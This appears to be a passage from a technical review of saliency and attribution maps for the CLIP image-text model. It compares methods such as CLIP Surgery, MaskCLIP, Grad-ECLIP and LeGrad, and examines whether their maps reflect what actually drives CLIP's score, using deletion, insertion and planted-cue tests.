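Many researchers who study language models had earlier made the opposite mistake of treating attention weights alone as explanations. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) objected that this ignores the vectors being weighted, and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. That length depends on both the weight and the original vector, so a patch with a large weight can still contribute almost nothing. For CLIP, the vector's direction also matters, because only the part that points towards the text embedding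 raises the score for that text.

*From What to How* (2025) found a similar gap between what CLIP's image encoder contains and what it uses. It switched off the components of the encoder that seemed most relevant to an image's match with its label, then measured how far the match fell. The results suggested that some components can be highly active without contributing to the output, and may even work against it. The study concerns components rather than patches, but it weakens the assumption that CLIP uses everything its vectors contain.

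Even a patch token's contribution differs from that of the matching square of the photograph, because earlier blocks have already mixed information between patches. Gandelsman and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their method covers only the direct effects of each part of the model, not the flow of information between layers. Content maps have the same problem.

### The gradient methods change the model too

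Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP to measure the missing contribution. They approximate the score near its current value with the gradient of the class token's attention output, and give patch $i$ the value

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big),\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{0c}}$$

where $c$ runs over the channels and $o_{0c}$ is channel $c$ of the class token's attention output. If $\lambda_i$ is the attention weight $a_{0i}$, this is content times weight, except that the gradient determines which directions in the value vector count. The ReLU keeps only patches that raise the score.

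The version Zhao and colleagues recommend departs from this derivation. They found the original attention weights too sparse to make a good map, so they replaced the softmax weights with similarities rescaled to between 0 and 1. They also ran the layer with one head instead of several.

Both changes affect how faithfully the maps explain the original model. Cui and Fan point out that the version of the rescaling they examined begins by dividing queries and keys by their lengths, which can reverse which of two patches gets more attention. For a query of (1, 0) and keys of (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414), the dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second patch gets more attention. After the division they are 0.8 and 0.707, so the first patch gets more.

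The change to one head reduced CLIP's accuracy to 2.22%. In an example with two images and their captions, the single-head model scored the correct pairs at 17.55 and 17.50, down from 29.10 and 35.06. One of the wrong pairs got 22.53, a higher score than either correct pair. Zhao and colleagues noticed that keeping several heads also highlights some of the object's surroundings. If the original CLIP uses those surroundings, a single head makes the map tidier by hiding them.

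Cui and Fan conclude that Grad-ECLIP explains the modified CLIP, not the original. Their evidence that the two models differ is very strong. But they go too far in calling it absurd for different models to have the same explanation, because two models can rely on the same region and still give different answers. The 2.22% figure shows that the map needs testing on the original CLIP, but it doesn't show that every map from the modified one is wrong.

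Their criticism doesn't vindicate CLIP Surgery either. Even if Zhao and colleagues' own method doesn't meet the standard, they are right that a feature can be present without affecting the score.

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) keeps the forward computation unchanged. For each layer, it computes the similarity between an average of the layer's tokens and the text, then takes the gradient of that similarity with respect to the attention weights. It drops negative gradients and averages the rest over heads, tokens and layers. On the OpenImages points, LeGrad scores 48.4 with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. This is not far below GEM's 50.9, though GEM's test may have used different weights. The result suggests that a map can find objects without changes to the model's attention.

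LeGrad still doesn't explain the exact score that CLIP reports. CLIP's score uses only the final class token, whereas LeGrad's equations use the average of all the tokens in every layer. LeGrad also measures sensitivity, which is how much a result would change if an attention weight changed. A patch with an attention weight close to zero, like the dog's side in the example, can have high sensitivity but contribute very little.

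### How far each map is from the score

The methods can be ranked by how much of the map comes from something that did not contribute to the score. The weighted contributions in *TraceCLIP* and in Gandelsman and colleagues' work are the reference point because they are terms of the image embedding. The table starts with the training-free map closest to those contributions.

| Map | Content it reads | How it combines patches | What it measures |
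|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors alone | Values that the class token averages | No combination | How well the content a patch offers the class token matches the text |
| ClearCLIP and NACLIP | The last block's values | Query-query similarity, or key-key similarity with a bonus for nearby patches | How well the content of similar or nearby patches matches the text |
| CLIP Surgery and GEM | Values from several blocks, plus the patch's vector where the second path starts | Self-self attention | The same, including some content that is absent from the image embedding |
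| MaskCLIP in a transformer, and SCLIP | The last block's values, its input and the feed-forward output | No combination, or query-query plus key-key similarity | What the last block would output for a patch under different attention |
| ProxyCLIP | The last block's values | Similarity according to DINO | How well CLIP's content matches the text across patches that another model groups together |

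MaskCLIP appears in two places because its ResNet version makes the map from the value vectors alone, while for transformers Zhou and colleagues also add back the block's input. That addition puts the transformer version further from the score than ClearCLIP, even though ClearCLIP introduces new attention weights and MaskCLIP doesn't.

ClearCLIP comes before CLIP Surgery here because it averages only values that also enter the image embedding. This order is debatable, since CLIP Surgery covers more of the blocks that contribute directly to the score, whereas ClearCLIP uses only the last one.

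*TraceCLIP*'s full segmentation method is hard to place in the ranking because the class token's weights affect which patches share information, but the final map doesn't show what each patch contributed.

ProxyCLIP departs furthest from the original model because another model, DINO, determines how CLIP's values combine. In the ablation in *ProxyCLIP* (2024), scaling DINO's similarities and adding a threshold raise the average segmentation score from 25.0 to 42.3, while CLIP's values, text vectors and image scores stay the same. Replacing DINO with Segment Anything would change the map again. A ProxyCLIP map can show which label CLIP's values favour in a region, but the region's outline comes largely from DINO.

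Distance from the score doesn't predict how well a method localizes objects. For example, ProxyCLIP segments images much better than the value vectors alone. Users who want accurate masks therefore have no reason to prefer methods at the top of the table. mIoU is also not a good basis for choosing a map to explain why CLIP gave a particular score.

### The case for a narrower explanation

Supporters of these maps can reply that, besides contribution, it is useful to know what information a model has stored and where. A map of content can show that CLIP's vectors describe a dog in the lower left of the image, even if the class token hardly used those vectors. For this claim, it does matter that CLIP Surgery adds no trained weights, because a newly trained layer could have supplied the information itself.

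The value map has an exact meaning in the original model, at least in the simplest case. Cui and Fan show that weighting a patch's values by the gradient of the class token's attention output, as Grad-ECLIP does before it applies $\lambda_i$, gives the derivative of the score with respect to the patch's attention weight:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{0i}}=\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{0c}}\,v_{ic}$$

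For a ResNet's pooling layer with one head, if the score is the plain dot product $F_I\cdot F_T$, its derivative with respect to a patch's attention weight is $\mathcal{F}(v_i)\cdot F_T$, the value that MaskCLIP assigns to the patch. The map therefore shows how much the score would rise per unit of extra attention to each patch. Multiplying this value by the patch's actual attention weight gives the patch's contribution to the score.

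In practice, the match is only approximate. A cosine score has another term, because extra attention to a patch can also change the length of the image embedding. Real models also have several attention heads, and transformers have further nonlinear steps. When a method averages the values of similar patches, the result describes the group, so a bright patch may itself contain little of the relevant content. Unlike DINO's similarities, though, the values are still connected to the score.

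This narrower explanation suits some uses well. Betti and colleagues use CLIP Surgery to see which visible features resemble the vector for a place. They call this feature attribution, although the term normally refers to how parts of an input affect a model's output. Their question is about content, so they don't need the class token's weights, which would add information about how CLIP summarizes the photograph.

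Knowing what each patch contains is not enough to find out why CLIP made a mistake. Gandelsman and colleagues studied CLIP's mistakes on Waterbirds, a dataset that places pictures of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 got only 47.7% right in the worst-performing combination of bird and background. This rose to 72.9% when they took the attention heads associated with locations and replaced their outputs with averages, so the background had been causing many of the errors.

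Suppose CLIP calls a land bird a water bird because of the lake behind it. A map for "bird" that covers only the bird could correctly show where CLIP stores information about birds, and it would get a high mSC, but it would not show why CLIP made the mistake. A faithful explanation of the mistake would have to highlight the lake, which would lower its mSC.

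## Tests of whether highlighted patches drive CLIP's score

One can test whether a highlighted patch matters to CLIP by changing the patch, rerunning the unmodified model and measuring how much the score changes. Li and colleagues evaluated CLIP Surgery's maps mainly with mIoU and mSC, which compare a map with hand-drawn object outlines, and did not run this test.

### A boat that CLIP recognizes by its water

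Suppose a photograph has three equal regions: a boat, the water around it and the sky. CLIP scores the photograph 0.30 for "boat" and a blank image 0.15. The water contributes 0.10 of the difference, the boat 0.04 and the sky 0.01. In the table, map A is brightest on the boat, while map B shows these three contributions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A region counts as "boat" if its value is at least 0.5.

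| | Boat | Water | Sky | IoU for "boat" | Score contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 100% | +80% |
| Map B | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0% | −17% |

Map B describes exactly what CLIP did, yet it scores lower on both measures. The human outline records where the boat is and doesn't depend on CLIP, so a separate boat detector that never ran CLIP could get a nearly perfect score. High mIoU or mSC is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if CLIP relies on the object, which is the point in dispute.

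Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their own localization tests mainly rationalize CLIP's prediction. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), which introduced the explanation method M2IB, notes that even a perfect attribution map can localize badly if the model extracts little useful information.

Judging maps by what a viewer expects also causes trouble with words for absent objects. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, call it a hallucination when the map for "cat" lights up on a dog. They trace the problem to the text vectors, which overlap. Over all pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, the cosine averages 0.59. If a map $M$ is linear in the text vector and $\theta$ is the angle between "dog" and "cat", then

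$$M_{\text{cat}}=\cos\theta\,M_{\text{dog}}+M_{\text{rest}}$$

where $M_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of "cat" that is perpendicular to "dog". Bilgiç and colleagues remove the shared directions from the text vector before drawing the map. But for a given image, CLIP's score is also linear in the normalized text vector, so the dog really may supply much of the score for "cat". If someone asks why CLIP gave a photograph of a dog 0.22 for "cat", a map that highlights the dog could be the right answer.

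### Removing and adding pixels

A deletion test replaces the image's pixels with a neutral fill in stages, starting with those that are brightest on the map, and runs the original CLIP on the altered image after each stage. If the map is faithful, CLIP's performance should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and reveals the pixels in the same order, and a faithful map should make performance rise quickly.

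For the boat, treat each region as one step and assume that the contributions simply add up:

| | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.26, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Map B | 0.20, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Now map B wins. Zhao and colleagues combine the two tests in the same way and call the result IMD, for insertion minus deletion:

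$$\mathrm{IMD}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathrm{Acc}^{(n)}_{\text{ins}}-\mathrm{Acc}^{(n)}_{\text{del}}\right)$$

Here Acc is CLIP's accuracy at step $n$, so the test measures whether CLIP still classifies images correctly. It tracks CLIP's score for one text only indirectly, because accuracy also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

Zhao and colleagues delete or insert 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps, so they stop at half the image. A random ranking would average an IMD of zero over the full range, but its IMD would be negative over this half, because at least 50% of the image stays visible during deletion and at most 50% is visible during insertion. Their tables have no random ranking. The closest they come to a baseline is the last layer's raw attention, which ignores the text.

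### The Grad-ECLIP comparison

Zhao and colleagues tested CLIP's ViT-B/16 on classification and retrieval. For classification, they used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which fall into 1,000 classes, and made each map with the correct class name as the text. For retrieval, they used COCO, where CLIP has to find the right image for a caption (image retrieval) or the right caption for an image (text retrieval). All scores use CLIP's first choice. GAME in the table is apparently the method that Li and colleagues list as Bi-Modal. The published headings for the COCO differences don't match the deletion and insertion scores, so the table here follows the scores.

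| Method | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet IMD | COCO image retrieval IMD | COCO text retrieval IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | −0.046 | −0.038 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.033 | 0.000 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | −0.017 | 0.012 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
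| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | −0.037 | −0.061 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.051 |

On ImageNet, CLIP Surgery comes second among the published methods. It nearly ties with Grad-ECLIP on insertion but is clearly worse on deletion, where MaskCLIP also beats it. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery makes the whole object almost equally bright in its map, so the first steps of deletion often fail to remove the pixels that matter most. One would expect this from value-value attention, which spreads the brightness of an important patch over similar ones.

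On COCO, CLIP Surgery does much worse. MaskCLIP, GAME and M2IB all beat it, and in text retrieval even raw attention does. When the pixels CLIP Surgery highlights most are removed first, CLIP still retrieves the right caption 23.8% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% when raw attention sets the order. So for whole captions, CLIP Surgery was worse at identifying the important pixels than raw attention, whose map doesn't depend on the caption.

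One possible reason is that CLIP Surgery draws on six blocks. When Zhao and colleagues added earlier layers to Grad-ECLIP's map, the map's IMD on image retrieval fell from 0.033 with one layer to −0.044 with four and −0.183 with eight. Bousselham and colleagues also found that LeGrad works best with fewer layers on ViT-B/16, though larger encoders needed more. But both methods combine layers differently from CLIP Surgery, so this explanation remains a guess.

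The version of Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights helps to separate what a patch contains from how much it contributes to the score. Like MaskCLIP, it uses the last block's values, and it uses the gradient only to weight the channels. On ImageNet it closes 0.069 of the 0.088 gap between MaskCLIP and Grad-ECLIP, so MaskCLIP's lack of attention weights explains little of its deficit there. The weights matter more on COCO, where Grad-ECLIP without them does worse than MaskCLIP. As Cui and Fan objected, even the full method doesn't use the model's true attention weights, so this isn't a clean test of the argument about contributions.

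The results answer part of Cui and Fan's criticism. Grad-ECLIP computes its map with a single-head version of CLIP that gets almost nothing right, but the accuracies in the table could only come from the ordinary model. The map therefore predicts which pixels the original CLIP depends on, and it does so better than the seven alternatives. Grad-ECLIP also still beats CLIP Surgery when the text is the class that CLIP predicted instead of the correct one (0.113 against 0.051).

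Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the differences in IMD on ImageNet, using t-tests that pair the steps of two curves. Neighbouring steps are nearly the same measurement, so the tests show little about how the ranking would vary between images.

The table omits RISE, which covers an image with many random masks and gives each region the average of the scores that CLIP produced while the region was visible. Zhao and colleagues did not measure it because it takes more than six seconds per image and treats the model as a black box. They conclude from example images that it explains CLIP worst of all the methods. Judging by appearance is odd here because RISE is the only one of these methods built directly on changes in the original score.

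### The user study

Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to predict which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. Each person answered five questions without explanations and then five with Grad-ECLIP maps. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%, or about 0.6 more correct answers out of five per person.

The questions with maps always came last, after extra examples, so practice could explain some of the gain. The published p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.065. No participant saw maps from CLIP Surgery or MaskCLIP, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

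### Different winners

Zhao and colleagues measured localization on 12,419 ImageNet images with object outlines. CLIP Surgery had the highest overlap with the outlines, 34.7%, followed by Grad-ECLIP with 28.7%, MaskCLIP with 24.8%, M2IB with 14.7% and Grad-CAM with 12.5%. GAME reached only 8.9%, yet its IMD is better than CLIP Surgery's on both COCO tasks and better than M2IB's and Grad-CAM's everywhere.

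Localization measures also give conflicting results. The brightest pixel lies on the object in 89.0% of Grad-ECLIP's maps and 57.6% of CLIP Surgery's. That test depends only on where one pixel falls, whereas overlap scores are higher when a map covers the whole object. CLIP Surgery's maps are evenly bright, which improves their overlap scores but worsens their results in the deletion test.

The same trait may inflate its insertion score. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which studies models that recognize actions in video, proves under idealized assumptions that a larger mask gets a higher insertion score merely because of its size, while the deletion score doesn't depend on size if the mask stays equally precise. It concludes that deletion is the more direct evidence, though its own method leads on deletion and not on insertion. *GRAPE* (2026), which studies medical images, calls insertion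 the more informative test, but its own maps are diffuse and do worse on deletion. The size argument applies only loosely to CLIP Surgery, because its map ranks all the pixels instead of cutting out a mask.

### Tests by other groups

LeGrad reports deletion tests on ImageNet with several OpenCLIP encoders. The tests leave out CLIP Surgery, GEM and MaskCLIP but include Gandelsman and colleagues' map of patch contributions, under the name TextSpan. In the table, "brightest first" means that the test removes the pixels with the highest map values first, and the accuracy is an average over the deletion steps.

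| ViT-B/16 | TextSpan | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, brightest first (lower is better) | 14.26 | 13.97 |
| Accuracy, dimmest first (higher is better) | 52.81 | 52.27 |
| Overlap with outlines, ImageNet | 40.26 | 58.66 |
| Average precision, ImageNet | 81.40 | 82.49 |
| Overlap on annotated points, OpenImages | 9.44 | 48.38 |

The two methods tie on faithfulness, but LeGrad's overlap (mIoU) on OpenImages is five times as high. Part of this gap comes from the threshold. Deletion and average precision depend only on the order of the pixels, and the two methods score nearly the same on both. Overlap counts only pixels above 0.5, so a map with a few very bright patches misses most of the object and gets a low mIoU, even if it ranks the pixels well.

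The M2IB paper tested ViT-B/32, again without any of the training-free corrections. One test multiplies each pixel by its map value, so that dim areas turn dark, and records how much the cosine with the caption falls. Another replaces the brightest quarter of the pixels with the average colour, fine-tunes CLIP on the altered images and measures how much its loss rises on normal ones. These are the results for 2,000 web images with captions:

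| Method | Drop in score (lower is better) | Rise in loss after retraining (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.96% | 2.29% |
| RISE | 1.12% | 3.15% |
| GAME | 1.63% | 7.66% |
| M2IB | 1.11% | 10.59% |

M2IB beats GAME on both tests here, but GAME beats M2IB on all three tasks in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. The two comparisons use different encoders, images and alterations, and *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* acknowledges that M2IB is sensitive to its settings. RISE nearly ties for first place in one column and comes third in the other. On chest X-rays, it had the largest drop in score of all the methods. Because the rankings vary this much, small differences in IMD are hard to trust.

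M2IB also passed a simpler check, in which its developers replaced the model's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the end. An explanation of the model should change when the weights do. MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery don't use the last block's query or key matrix to make their maps, so randomizing those two matrices would not change a single-text map. It would change CLIP's score, though, because the class token would attend to different patches.

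No deletion or insertion results seem to exist for GEM, SCLIP, NACLIP or ClearCLIP. The only evidence on whether these maps are faithful is therefore one comparison that covers two of them and was run by the developers of a rival method.

### CLIP Surgery as an attribution tool

Betti and colleagues studied models that match images with places. They sorted CLIP Surgery's maps of ordinary photographs by eye, according to whether the maps highlighted landmarks, landscapes, text or other cues such as street furniture. For satellite images, they cut out the highlighted regions from 50 images around each of four cities and used an algorithm to group crops that looked alike. The groups included roads, roundabouts, ports and stadiums.

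Betti and colleagues did not check whether the highlighted features affect the match. Grouping the crops shows that the highlights fall on recognizable kinds of things, but that could be true even if those things had no effect on the match. The check matters because they suggest using the maps to detect reliance on irrelevant features. A simple first test would have been to cover a highlighted street sign and measure the image's match with the location again.

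### What altered images leave open

Deletion tests show CLIP images unlike those it was trained on. If the score drops after scattered pixels turn grey, CLIP may have lost a useful cue or may simply be reacting to a strange picture. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, reduce this problem by altering less. They keep each image patch and word with probability $p$ and measure how well an explanation predicts the resulting score:

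$$\mathfrak{F}_p=\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\left(S(M)-\hat S(M)\right)^2\right]$$

$S(M)$ is CLIP's actual score when only the parts in $M$ are visible, and $\hat S(M)$ is the explanation's prediction of that score. With $p=0.9$, about 20 of 196 patches are hidden. Baniecki and colleagues also found that explanations with a value for each pair of parts do better than those with one value per part. If the water in the example counted towards "boat" only when a hull was visible, an ordinary heat map couldn't show this, because it has only one value per part.

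Retraining the model on the altered images, as in the M2IB test, makes those images familiar to it. But the test then measures the retrained model, while the dispute is about how to explain the original one.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed patches. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets them to zero, while *GRAPE* uses the average colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Blurring the water around a boat leaves a large blue area that CLIP may still recognize as water, so the test could underestimate how much the water affects the score. A black fill removes the blue but adds a dark shape with hard edges.

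The choice of encoder can also change the outcome. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) found that insertion and deletion agree less well for CLIP's ResNet-101, apparently because many broad regions of the image match the text on their own. Zhao and colleagues tested only ViT-B/16, so their results don't cover CLIP Surgery on ResNets, where its contrast was highest.

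### Planting a cue

A more decisive test would add a background cue whose effect on the original model is known. CLIP can read words in images, so the cue could be a small sign behind the main object. The experimenter would make two versions of each photograph, one with a blank sign and one with "boat" printed on it, and run the unmodified CLIP on both:

$$\Delta=S(I_{\text{word}},\text{"boat"})-S(I_{\text{blank}},\text{"boat"})$$

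$\Delta$ is the effect of the word. Both versions look like ordinary photographs, so no fill is needed. Each method then produces a map for "boat" from the version with the word, and the experimenter records how bright the sign is on that map compared with the rest of the image. Varying the sign's size, position and lettering would give values of $\Delta$ from almost zero to large.

In a faithful map, the sign's brightness should rise with $\Delta$. The most informative cases would be signs whose patch vectors match "boat" well but barely affect the score. If one sign raises the score from 0.24 to 0.29 and another only to 0.241, a map that highlights both equally shows what the patches contain rather than how much they affect the score. Comparing the unmodified map, MaskCLIP, CLIP Surgery, GEM, ClearCLIP and Grad-ECLIP on the same pairs would test Zhao and colleagues' objection directly.

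Waterbirds could supply a second version of the test, since the same bird can be placed on a land or water background. Gandelsman and colleagues didn't test whether the corrected maps reveal the background's influence there. LeGrad's developers ran a similar controlled test with FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds for judging explanations part by part. Nobody seems to have published a planted-cue test that includes CLIP Surgery, GEM or MaskCLIP.
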